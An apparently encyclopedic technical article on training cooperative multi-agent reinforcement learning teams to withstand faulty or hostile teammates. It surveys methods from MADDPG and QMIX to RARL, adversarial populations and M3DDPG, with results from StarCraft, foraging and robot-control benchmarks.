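# Training cooperative agents against adversarial or Byzantine teammates

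## Cooperative multi-agent learning and faulty or hostile teammates

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn, by trial and error, to act as a team. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that turns what it has observed into an action, and training adjusts all the policies together so that the team earns as much reward as possible. Applications include traffic lights, self-driving cars and cellular base stations. Ordinary training methods are designed for teams in which every member keeps doing its part. But a robot in a swarm can break down, or an intruder can take over one node of a network, and a team that never trained with such a member may fail at a task it had mastered. Robust training methods aim to prevent this by teaching the other members to carry on when a teammate is faulty or hostile.

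### The team as a decision problem

Researchers usually model such a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Time runs in steps. At each step the world is in some state that no agent sees in full, and every agent picks an action on the strength of its own observations. The state then changes, each agent gets a new observation, and the team gets one reward. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, builds the model from nine ingredients:

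$$(I, S, A, \Omega, T, O, R, H, \gamma)$$

Here $I$ is the set of agents, $S$ the set of states, and $A$ holds, for each agent $i$, the set $A_i$ of actions open to it. The actions of all the agents at one step form the joint action $\mathbf{a}$. $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that the joint action moves the world from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward for it. $\Omega$ likewise holds the observations each agent can receive, and $O$ gives their probabilities. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Since an agent never sees the state itself, it does better to remember its history $h_i$ of past observations and actions, so its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. The team looks for the joint policy $\pi$ with the highest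 expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right]$$

The problem is cooperative because all agents share a single reward function, so none can gain by making another lose. The reward depends on the joint action, so a bad move by one agent lowers the reward for every agent, and no agent can tell from the reward alone which one made the move.

Exact solutions are feasible only for tiny problems. A single-agent problem with a fully visible state can be solved in polynomial time, whereas solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which in the worst case means essentially doubly exponential running time. Practical methods use learned approximations, and most rely on centralised training with decentralised execution, the dominant approach to cooperative learning according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Training typically takes place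 in a simulator, where the algorithm may use the true state and all agents' actions and policies, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. Afterwards each agent acts only on its own history. A designer can therefore label a faulty or hostile agent during training, but in deployment the other agents have to identify it themselves, if they can.

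### Centralised critics and value factorisation

One family of methods trains each agent's policy, called an actor, with the help of a critic, a learned function that estimates future reward. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, introduced an early and influential version, MADDPG. Its critic $Q(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ takes in the observations and actions of all $N$ agents, while each actor takes in only its own observation. Training alternates between moving the critic towards a target and adjusting each actor so that its own action raises the critic's estimate. The target is $y = r + \gamma Q'(\mathbf{x}', a'_1, \dots, a'_N)$, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimated value of the next step, where the next actions come from slowly updated copies of the agents' policies. To an agent that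 ignores its teammates' actions, the world seems to keep changing as they learn, but once the critic has those actions as inputs, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next stay fixed. Amato notes that MADDPG is no longer widely used, but a critic with a separate input for each teammate's action is a natural tool for estimating what would happen if a teammate acted badly, and the early minimax methods use it for this purpose.

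MAPPO has largely taken its place. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested MAPPO on four sets of tasks in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. MAPPO's critic, $V(s)$, estimates the value of a state and does not take actions as input. For each step, the algorithm computes an advantage, in the simplest form $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which measures how much better things went than the critic predicted. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable. It also clips the ratio between an action's new and old probability to a narrow band around 1, which discourages large policy changes in any one update. Agents with the same kinds of observations and actions usually share one network.

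Value factorisation does without a separate actor. In Q-learning an agent learns a value for each action and takes the highest, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team, so nobody can simply look up the best one. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, split the team's value into a sum with one term per agent:

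$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

Their method, VDN, trains the sum against the shared reward, and each agent then picks the action with the highest $Q_i$. A single $Q_i$ is a utility and does not estimate a return by itself, as *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, so an agent cannot use it to judge how the team is doing. QMIX replaces the sum with a small mixing network whose weights cannot be negative. Raising one agent's value therefore never lowers the team's, and the agents' individually best actions together form the best joint action. The scheme fails when an agent's best move depends on what another does at the same moment.

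### Why a trained team depends on its members

All four algorithms assume in their value estimates that teammates will cooperate. MADDPG's target uses the actions that the current policies would choose next, and MAPPO's critic learns the value of a state when the whole team follows its current policies. VDN and QMIX make the strongest assumption, computing their targets as if every agent will take its best action at the next step. Apart from some random exploration, a team also learns almost entirely from the experience of cooperating agents, so it has little chance to learn how to respond when a teammate abandons a fight.

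Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much one compromised agent can harm a cooperative team. They trained a team of five with QMIX to win a small battle in the video game StarCraft II, then took control of one unit and left the other four with their original policies. The team won 99.8% of its games without interference, 3.4% when the controlled unit acted at random, and none of 500 when the unit followed an adversarial policy, trained by reinforcement learning to lower the team's reward. The average reward fell from 20 to 11.1 under random actions and to 9.4 under the adversarial policy, so most of the loss came from having one unreliable member, and deliberate sabotage added a little more. The adversarial unit left the group at once, hid until its allies were nearly dead, and then walked towards the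 enemy to be killed.

Results on the same battle from Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, suggest that having four cooperating units instead of five does not by itself explain the losses. A plain MAPPO team's win rate fell from 96% to zero against a trained attacker, but a team that had trained against the attack, and knew what type of adversary it faced, still won 75% of the time. The battle was still winnable, but the plain team had never learned how to win it with a hostile teammate.

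Tuning a team to perform better under normal conditions does not reliably make it robust. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 82,000 experiments on robot hands, drones, traffic signals and power grids. Settings that improved cooperation also helped under mild disturbances, but the link weakened as the disturbances grew. Sharing one network among all agents, a standard way to save resources, could make a team less robust.

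### What the attacker may do

A threat model specifies which team members the attacker controls, how many, for how long, and with what aim, as well as what the defending members know.

The choice of victim affects how much a test proves. Lin and colleagues chose one unit in advance. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, attacked every member in turn, which guards against picking a victim the team could easily do without. Nearly all studies compromise a single member. Li, Guo and colleagues regard compromising several at once as a straightforward extension, but in a team of four or five, a second compromised member may leave too few agents for the task to be possible.

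An attacker usually controls an agent for the whole episode, meaning one full run of the task. Weaker attackers act only occasionally, or under an attack budget that caps how many actions they may override. In their 2025 experiments, Li and colleagues used the mixed policy $\epsilon\hat{\pi} + (1-\epsilon)\pi$, in which the bad policy $\hat{\pi}$ replaces the normal policy $\pi$ with probability $\epsilon$. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.2 when one agent was faulty and 0.1 when all agents were. Robustness in one setting did not reliably carry over to the other, so a good score under one threat model is weak evidence of robustness under another.

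The usual aim is to make the team's return as low as possible. If the defenders' policies stay fixed, they are, from the attacker's side, just part of the environment, and the attacker faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem:

$$\min_{\hat{\pi}^v} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right]$$

where $v$ is the controlled member. Li and colleagues use this argument to prove that a most harmful attacker always exists. Finding it is another matter. An experimenter trains an attacker and hopes that it comes close, and if training stops short, the team looks safer than it is. An attacker may also want something other than the team's failure, which is the case Kazari and Dán set out to cover.

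Research commonly assumes that the cooperative agents do not know which teammate has become adversarial, or whether any has, and that they must cope using fixed policies and local observations. Some theoretical work makes the easier assumption that the team knows its adversary.

### Byzantine, crashed, random and malicious members

The term Byzantine comes from a story in distributed computing about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. A Byzantine teammate may do anything, through fault or malice, and the others are not told which member it is. A crashed teammate stops acting and leaves the team one short. A random teammate acts without regard to the task, so it gets in the way and can confuse allies who try to infer its intentions. A malicious teammate chooses its actions to do harm.

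For a given team, the worst malicious member does at least as much damage as a crashed or random one, because it could imitate either. The team's performance in the worst case is therefore a lower bound on its performance in the milder ones, though that bound may be low. Agents that have learned to distrust a teammate may ignore help from one that fails only part of the time, so some researchers train on random faults as well as attacks.

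### Three recurring test environments

Level-Based Foraging is a grid world in which agents collect food. Each agent and food item has a numerical level, and agents next to an item can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. In the cooperative versions used for robustness tests, no agent can collect anything alone, so a compromised agent can do harm just by staying away. It can also waste its teammates' time by approaching an item and leaving before they collect it.

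The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge consists of small battles against a computer-controlled army. Each agent commands one unit and sees only what is within that unit's range. Maps are named for the forces involved. In 2s3z, each side has two Stalkers and three Zealots, and in 4m vs 3m, four marines fight three. Li and colleagues chose 4m vs 3m because a single traitor makes it an even fight. Besides deserting, a traitor can mislead its allies. In one of their games, the traitor moved down the map and drew two allies after it, leaving the last to face three enemies alone. In another, it stepped forward and two damaged allies retreated as if help had come, which exposed a third ally that the enemy then killed.

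Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG in the particle environments, which place simple moving bodies on a plane with a few landmarks. In the task called Spread, or cooperative navigation, the agents must cover all the landmarks, and they lose reward when they collide. A hostile teammate can leave its landmark uncovered or ram the others. In predator-prey, slower agents hunt a faster one, and a hostile hunter can leave a gap for the prey to escape through. Several of these tasks include an "adversary", but it is a declared opponent rather than a teammate.

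Kazari and Dán ran plain MAPPO in all three environments, with and without an attacker trained to minimise the team's reward.

| Task | Team size | Measure | No attack | One hostile member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 5 | Normalised reward | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Spread | 3 | Normalised reward | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 5 | Win rate | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| StarCraft, MMM | 10 | Win rate | 1.00 | 0.46 |

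The rows are not directly comparable. A normalised reward of zero marks the bottom of the range in that experiment, not a total failure. In foraging, the scale runs from 0.40 to 0.74, so the drop in normalised reward from 0.97 to 0.24 is a drop in actual reward from about 0.73 to 0.48. Win rates also exaggerate the damage, because a narrow defeat counts the same as a rout. The team of ten on the MMM map still won nearly half its battles, which suggests that a larger team can cope better with one hostile teammate, although the two StarCraft maps differ in more than team size.

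## Single-agent training against an adversary

Training against a learned adversary began in robot control, as a way to handle simulator errors rather than sabotage. A policy that works in a simulator can make a real robot fall over because the robot's weight and friction differ a little from the simulated values. Researchers found that they could treat these errors as an opponent's actions and train the robot to withstand them. Methods for training teams with hostile members came later and share the mathematics and difficulties of this earlier work.

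### Robust decision processes and the disturber

A Markov decision process is the one-agent version of a Dec-POMDP, with the whole state in view. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer does not know the transition probabilities $T$ exactly, only that they lie somewhere in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{T}$. The aim is the policy that does best under the worst of them:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi, T}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

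Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) and Iyengar (2005) published efficient algorithms for problems small enough to list every state in a table. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) identifies two obstacles to using them more widely: designers have no guidance on what the uncertainty set should contain, and it is unclear how to extend the algorithms to neural networks.

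Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (a conference paper of 2000, followed by a journal version in 2005), started from a branch of control theory called H-infinity control. It represents the gap between the model and the real machine as a disturbance $w$ acting on the model, and looks for a controller that keeps errors small whatever the disturbance does. Morimoto and Doya turned this into a contest between two learners. The actor chooses the control input $u$, the disturber chooses $w$, and both affect the same score:

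$$q = r(x, u) + c^2 \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the state and $r$ is the ordinary reward. The actor tries to raise the long-run total of $q$, and the disturber tries to lower it. The last term grows with the disturbance, so it penalizes the disturber for large disturbances, and the constant $c$ scales this penalty. If $c$ is too small, the game has no solution.

Morimoto and Doya tested the method on a pendulum that the controller had to swing up and balance. Both the robust controller and an ordinary one learned to do this with a weight of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. When the researchers raised the weight to 3 kg and the friction coefficient to 0.3, only the robust controller still succeeded. On the original pendulum, however, the ordinary controller needed fewer swings.

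### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea to neural networks and more complicated simulated robots. Their method, RARL, trains a protagonist with policy $\pi$ and an adversary with policy $\hat{\pi}$. At every step both see the full state, the protagonist moves its joints with action $a_t$, and the adversary pushes on the robot with action $\hat{a}_t$. The protagonist receives the reward and the adversary receives its negative, which makes the game zero-sum:

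$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\hat{\pi}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t, \hat{a}_t)\right]$$

The ideal outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can do better by changing its own policy alone. Computing one exactly takes time exponential in the number of actions, so RARL trains the two policies in turn. It starts with random policies and holds the adversary's fixed while the protagonist improves over several rounds of simulated episodes. Then it freezes the protagonist's policy and trains the adversary the same way, with the sign of the reward reversed. Training repeats this cycle 500 times for most tasks. Each improvement step uses TRPO, a forerunner of the algorithm behind MAPPO. Both algorithms limit how far a policy can move in one update.

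The adversary applies forces to the robot rather than controlling its motors. The designer chooses where these forces act, picking points where they can disrupt the robot, and a cap on the force determines the difficulty. RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning when the cap is zero. Learning becomes unstable if the cap is very high, and in the extreme the adversary can always prevent the protagonist from doing its task.

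Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points. The table gives the score of the best policy from each method when nothing disturbs the robot.

| Simulated robot | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (pole on a cart) | Centre of the pole | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
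| Swimmer (three-link swimmer) | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper (one-legged jumper) | Foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2d (two-legged walker) | Both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

RARL's best policy was 7–8% better on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and about 1% worse on Swimmer and Hopper. Its average over all 50 runs was higher on all four tasks, so one benefit was fewer bad training runs. The adversary may have helped simply by making the protagonist practise difficult situations.

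Two further tests measured robustness. In the first, the experimenters froze each trained protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. RARL's policies kept more of their reward than the ordinary ones, but the new adversary pushed at the same points as the old one, so RARL's protagonist had already trained against similar attacks. The second test changed the mass of the robot's body or the friction of the ground to values not used in training for either method. RARL scored higher for most combinations of mass and friction.

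The adversaries also learned sensible tactics, such as pushing the pole in the direction of travel when the cart was moving fast with the pole upright. The cart then had to speed up further to stay under the pole, and might run out of track. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down.

### Replacing an action or blending it

Tessler and colleagues moved the attack from the robot's body to its decisions, and defined two ways for an adversary to interfere with an action. In the probabilistic action-robust decision process, or PR-MDP, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$:

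$$\pi^{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\hat{\pi}(a \mid s)$$

In the noisy action-robust decision process, or NR-MDP, the adversary interferes at every step, but only with weight $\alpha$:

$$a^{\text{executed}} = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\hat{a}$$

Replacement resembles a sudden shove, and blending a constant force such as the extra weight of a heavier robot. In both cases the designer chooses a single number, $\alpha$, instead of specifying an uncertainty set. The PR-MDP is a robust Markov decision process whose uncertainty set follows from $\alpha$.

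The replacement formula is the same mixture that Li and colleagues used in 2025 to model a teammate that misbehaves part of the time. If a team is treated as a single agent and each robot as one of its limbs, an intruder who sometimes takes over one robot is a PR-MDP adversary with access to one limb. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 for that limb models permanent capture. For values between 0 and 1, the match is imperfect because the PR-MDP makes a new random draw at every step to decide whether the adversary acts, whereas a real intruder might hold a robot for a long stretch. Blending is a poorer model of a takeover because part of the intended action always gets through, and because many team tasks have discrete actions, such as "attack" and "move left", that cannot be mixed.

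The PR-MDP is also easier to solve. It always has a deterministic optimal policy, and the order in which the players commit to their policies does not change the game's value. Tessler and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges to that value when every computation is exact. In an NR-MDP, the agent may need to randomise. Their neural-network method for it learns deterministic policies and is a heuristic. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) keeps the replacement model but treats the probability of replacement as an upper limit.

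On Hopper, the replacement method worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15, while the blending method showed no clear pattern. Both methods also beat ordinary training on most of the other robots, often even without disturbances. For the replacement method, this gain depended on letting the adversary interfere while the agent gathered experience, since using the robust objective on undisturbed experience was not enough. On InvertedPendulum, the replacement method did worse than ordinary training, possibly because an adversary of that strength made it impossible to balance the pole, or because the settings were carried over from Hopper.

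### Overfitting to a single adversary

An agent that trains against one adversary may learn that adversary's habits instead of becoming robust. Pinto and colleagues expected this with a fixed adversary, so they had theirs keep learning. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) argued in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that the problem remains even when the adversary learns. They imagine a robot walking east while an adversary controls a wind from the north or south. If the adversary always blows from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north there, and may topple when the wind stops or comes from the south. Adding random noise to the adversary's action does not help much. With a little noise, the robot can still counter the wind, and with a lot, it learns that gusts cancel out on average. The robot needs to expect a strong wind that persists in one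 direction, without knowing which.

Their method, RAP, therefore trains the agent against $n$ adversaries at once:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\hat{\pi}_1, \dots, \hat{\pi}_n} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t + \alpha \hat{a}^i_t)\right]$$

At the start of each episode, the algorithm picks one adversary at random, and that adversary adds its action to the agent's throughout the episode. The agent learns from every episode, but each adversary learns only from its own. The objective does not reward the adversaries for being different, but they start from different random networks, and if the agent becomes too specialised against one of them, another can earn more reward by disturbing the agent in a different way.

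To test for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries between separate training runs. Agents trained with one adversary scored well against it but very badly against adversaries from other runs, although all the adversaries had the same powers. Agents trained with three adversaries held up against the swapped ones. The researchers acknowledge that this may have been because adversaries in a group of three were weaker, so they also tested the agents on robots with altered friction. The scores below are averages over ten training runs and eight of these friction tests.

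| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

Domain randomisation, the usual alternative, varies the robot's mass and friction at random during training. It did slightly better than RAP on two robots but failed on HalfCheetah, where the agent had specialised in low-friction ground and did worse on other ground. The evidence for using populations of adversaries is strong on Hopper, moderate on HalfCheetah and thin on Ant, where five adversaries did no better than one. On Hopper, performance peaked at three adversaries and then declined, possibly because the total amount of training was fixed and each adversary in a larger population got less of it.

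Vinitsky and colleagues had no firm explanation for why the population helps. It may come closer to the random mixture of attacks that an ideal opponent would use, or it may just make it more likely that at least one adversary is strong. Large sets of opponents were already common in competitive games. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program that trained against specialised exploiters and its own past versions. Later work on cooperative teams also builds populations of attackers.

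### Instability and local solutions

Alternating training can also settle on the wrong answer. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, show this with a game in which each player chooses one number:

$$\max_{\theta} \min_{\omega} \; \theta^2\omega^2 - \theta\omega$$

The equilibrium is at $\theta = \omega = 0$, where the score is 0. But the slope is also zero for both players wherever $\theta\omega = 0.5$, so gradient methods stop there too. The score on this curve is −0.25, the worst the protagonist can get, and the protagonist could improve it by moving in either direction. Kamalaruban and colleagues proved that standard gradient training always ends on this curve if $\theta\omega$ starts above 0.5. A neural network has many such directions, and they argue that the chance of starting on the right side of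 the curve in all of them shrinks exponentially with their number.

One remedy is to add random noise to every update of the players' parameters, which in effect samples from a mixture of policies instead of searching for a single best pair. In experiments with blended actions, this gave better results than two gradient methods across a range of body masses and friction values, and it worked on InvertedPendulum. This does not quite reverse the failure that Tessler and colleagues reported, because theirs involved replaced actions. In another experiment, noisy updates without an adversary matched or beat gradient training with an adversary, so some of the improvement probably comes from the noise rather than from solving the game better.

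Even a one-dimensional linear system can go wrong. Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), study systems of the form

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Cw_t, \qquad u_t = -Kx_t, \qquad w_t = -Lx_t$$

where the protagonist learns $K$ and the adversary learns $L$. As in Morimoto and Doya's game, the adversary pays for large disturbances. Each step multiplies the state by $A - BK - CL$, so the system is stable only if this number lies between −1 and 1. In their example $A = 2.7$, $B = -0.45$ and $C = -0.15$. Starting from $K = -4.6$ and no adversary, the multiplier is 0.63, which is comfortably stable. But as the adversary learns, $L$ rises without settling, and once it passes about 2.5 the state grows at every step.

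Starting from $K = -6.6$ avoids this, because that controller can withstand the worst adversary. Training can still fail if each player fully adapts to the other in turn. The adversary settles at $L = -2.56$, and the protagonist then learns to exploit it, which is an extreme form of overfitting to an opponent. Because the adversary's penalty for its disturbances is subtracted from the protagonist's cost, the protagonist can lower that cost without limit by letting the state grow, which makes the disturbances larger.

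Zhang and colleagues proved that training converges for linear systems if the initial controller can withstand the worst disturbance and the adversary finds its best response before each small step by the protagonist. They also gave a way to find such a controller. In their simulations, simpler schemes also often worked from a good starting point. The convergence analysis in *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* is also limited to linear systems, and neural networks have no comparable guarantee.

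Other fixes start the agent against an easier adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) treats one player as a leader who anticipates the other's response, and regulates the adversary so that the agent faces progressively harder conditions. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) rewards both players for acting somewhat randomly, which simplifies the optimisation problem. It also makes the adversary gradually more rational during training.

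### From one agent to a team

As late as 2020, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* described robustness to model error as well studied for single agents but not for multiple agents. A hostile teammate can also harm the team by withholding its own work, whereas the robot that RARL's adversary pushes keeps the use of all its motors. In foraging, the loss of that teammate's work may be damaging enough by itself.

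The protagonist in RARL sees the full state, so it can correct for a push as soon as it takes effect, but a team member sees only its surroundings. It may not notice that an ally has deserted until the battle is nearly lost, and it must remember past observations to tell a deserter from an ally that has moved out of sight. Vinitsky and colleagues note that RAP's agents, which had almost no memory, could not work out which adversary they were facing.

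RARL also clearly separates the protagonist from its opponent. By contrast, in a team of five with at most one traitor, each loyal member has to allow for the possibility that everyone is loyal or that any one of the other four is not. The right response differs across these five cases, so a policy that guards against all four teammates at once may do badly when everyone is loyal.

Finally, a team has several learners on the defending side. When RARL freezes the adversary, its single protagonist has an ordinary learning problem, but freezing a traitor in a team still leaves its teammates adapting to one another. A centralised critic like MADDPG's reduces this difficulty during training. M3DDPG, an early robust method for teams, builds its worst case into such a critic.

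## Minimax training over teammates' actions

RARL trained a robot against one opponent that had its own policy network. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for several agents that doesn't need this extra network. The method, minimax multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (M3DDPG), builds on MADDPG, whose critic already takes every agent's action as an input. M3DDPG uses the critic to find the other agents' actions that would harm agent $i$ most, then trains agent $i$ as though the others had chosen them.

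### From MADDPG to a worst-case critic

MADDPG gives each agent $i$ its own critic $Q_i$ and its own reward $r_i$, so it covers competing agents as well as teams. The algorithm stores past experience in a memory and draws random samples from it. For each sample, it adjusts the parameters $\theta_i$ of agent $i$'s policy $\mu_i$ in the direction

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\;\nabla_{a_i}Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)\Big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}$$

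The left factor measures how the agent's action changes with its parameters, and the right factor measures how the critic's estimate changes with that action. The critic receives the other agents' actions as recorded in the sample.

M3DDPG changes the objective to

$$\max_{\theta_i}\;\min_{a^t_{j\neq i}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_i(s_t, a^t_1, \dots, a^t_N)\right], \qquad a^t_i = \mu_i(o^t_i)$$

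where the minimum runs over the actions of all the other agents at every time step. A harmful action now also leads to worse states later, so the critic has to estimate how the damage builds up. Li and colleagues define a worst-case critic $Q^M_i$ that does this recursively:

$$Q^M_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N) = r_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\min_{a'_{j\neq i}} Q^M_i(s', a'_1, \dots, a'_N)\right], \qquad a'_i = \mu_i(o'_i)$$

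This critic takes the current actions as given, and the worst case begins at the next step. The training target follows directly. MADDPG's target fills in the others' next actions from their current policies, and M3DDPG's fills in the most harmful ones:

$$y = r_i + \gamma \min_{a'_{j\neq i}} Q^{M\prime}_i(\mathbf{x}', a'_1, \dots, a'_N)$$

The policy update changes in the same way. It replaces the others' recorded actions with the ones that minimise $Q^M_i$, then adjusts agent $i$'s own action to increase $Q^M_i$. Because the minimum is inside the maximum, the imagined adversaries choose their actions after agent $i$ has chosen, using all the information available to the critic. A real traitor would have less information, since it acts at the same time as everyone else and on its own observations.

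*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) points out that M3DDPG guards only against other agents' actions, not against noisy observations or changed dynamics. Other methods keep the teammates loyal and make the environment the adversary. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, an imaginary player called nature picks the least favourable rewards for each agent. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) adapts VDN and QMIX to a single worst-case model of the environment that the whole team shares. Its guarantee holds only if the real environment lies inside the chosen uncertainty set.

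### One gradient step in place of the minimum

Finding the exact minimum is impractical. The actions are continuous and the critic is a neural network with many hills and valleys, so each training update would need a long search of its own. M3DDPG takes a single step downhill instead. It starts from the action $a_j$ that each other agent would normally take and shifts it by

$$\hat{\epsilon}_j = -\alpha_j \nabla_{a_j} Q^M_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)$$

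The gradient step is the most damaging small change to teammates' actions if the critic is approximately linear near the current actions. Li and colleagues borrowed the idea from image classification, where researchers train networks on images altered slightly in the most misleading direction. The step adds only one extra gradient computation to each update.

A critic with one teammate and one number for its action shows how much the shortcut can miss. Let the teammate's action $a$ lie between −1 and 1, and let

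$$Q(a) = -(a-1)^2$$

The teammate helps most at $a = 1$, where the value is 0. Suppose it currently plays $a = 0.5$, for a value of −0.25. The slope there is $-2(a-1) = 1$, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the step moves it to $a = 0.4$, for a value of −0.36. The true worst case is $a = -1$, with a value of −4. Agent $i$ therefore trains against a slightly less helpful teammate and never against a hostile one.

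With $\alpha = 0$, the shift disappears and M3DDPG becomes MADDPG. As $\alpha$ grows, the imagined behaviour becomes more harmful, but the straight-line approximation also gets worse, and Li and colleagues warn that the agents may then fail to learn good policies. In the example, $\alpha = 1.5$ lands exactly on the worst action, while $\alpha = 10$ leads to $a = -9.5$, far outside the allowed range, where the critic's estimate is meaningless. No single value of $\alpha$ works for every action. At $a = 0.9$, the slope is only 0.2, so reaching the worst action would take $\alpha = 9.5$. At $a = 1$, where the teammate has learned to cooperate perfectly, the slope is zero, so no value of $\alpha$ produces an imagined attack.

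Li and colleagues found that a fixed $\alpha$ could make training very unstable, because the size of the gradients changes as the critic learns. They tried two normalised versions. Writing $g$ for the gradient $\nabla_{a_j}Q^M_i$, these are

$$\hat{\epsilon}_j = -\alpha_j\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{\epsilon}_j = -\alpha_j\lVert a_j\rVert\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

The left version always moves the action by a distance $\alpha_j$ and generally worked well. Training was still unstable in some harder tasks, possibly because the actions varied so much in size that a fixed shift could be much larger than a small action. The right version makes the shift proportional to the action, so in the example it moves the teammate's action from 0.5 to 0.45, and it leaves an action of zero unchanged.

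Taking more steps would require more computing time and could still miss the worst action. With $Q(a) = -(a-0.2)^2$ and a current action of 0.5, the value falls as $a$ increases, so a long series of small steps ends at $a = 1$ with a value of −0.64. The worst action is again $a = -1$, with a value of −1.44. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their agents explore only situations that are locally the worst, and may behave poorly against opponents with drastically different strategies.

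### Tests against opponents

The experiments used four of the particle environments, each with a cooperating side and one declared adversary.

| Task | Cooperating side | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Covert communication | A speaker sends a message to a listener, using a secret key | Tries to read the message without the key |
| Keep-away | Two agents try to hold a landmark and push the adversary away | Tries to occupy the landmark |
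| Physical deception | Two agents must reach a target landmark without revealing which of two it is | Tries to reach the target without knowing which it is |
| Predator-prey | Three slow predators chase a prey around two obstacles | A faster prey tries to escape |

Li and colleagues trained M3DDPG and MADDPG versions of both the cooperating agents and their adversaries, then tested every pairing on the same 2,500 configurations of landmarks and starting positions. In all four tasks, the cooperating side scored highest when M3DDPG agents faced a MADDPG adversary and lowest when MADDPG agents faced an M3DDPG adversary. M3DDPG therefore produced better players on both sides, but these results do not show whether the advantage came from robustness or general skill.

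A second experiment tested robustness more directly. The researchers froze the trained cooperating agents and trained a new adversary from scratch, whose reward was the negative of theirs. The adversary's aims in these tasks normally conflict only partly with the agents', so a purely disruptive adversary behaves differently from any the agents had encountered in training. The M3DDPG agents kept a higher reward than the MADDPG agents in all four tasks. The damage the adversary could do also depended on the task. It could hardly break the encryption without the key, but in physical deception a clever adversary could infer the target from the agents' first moves.

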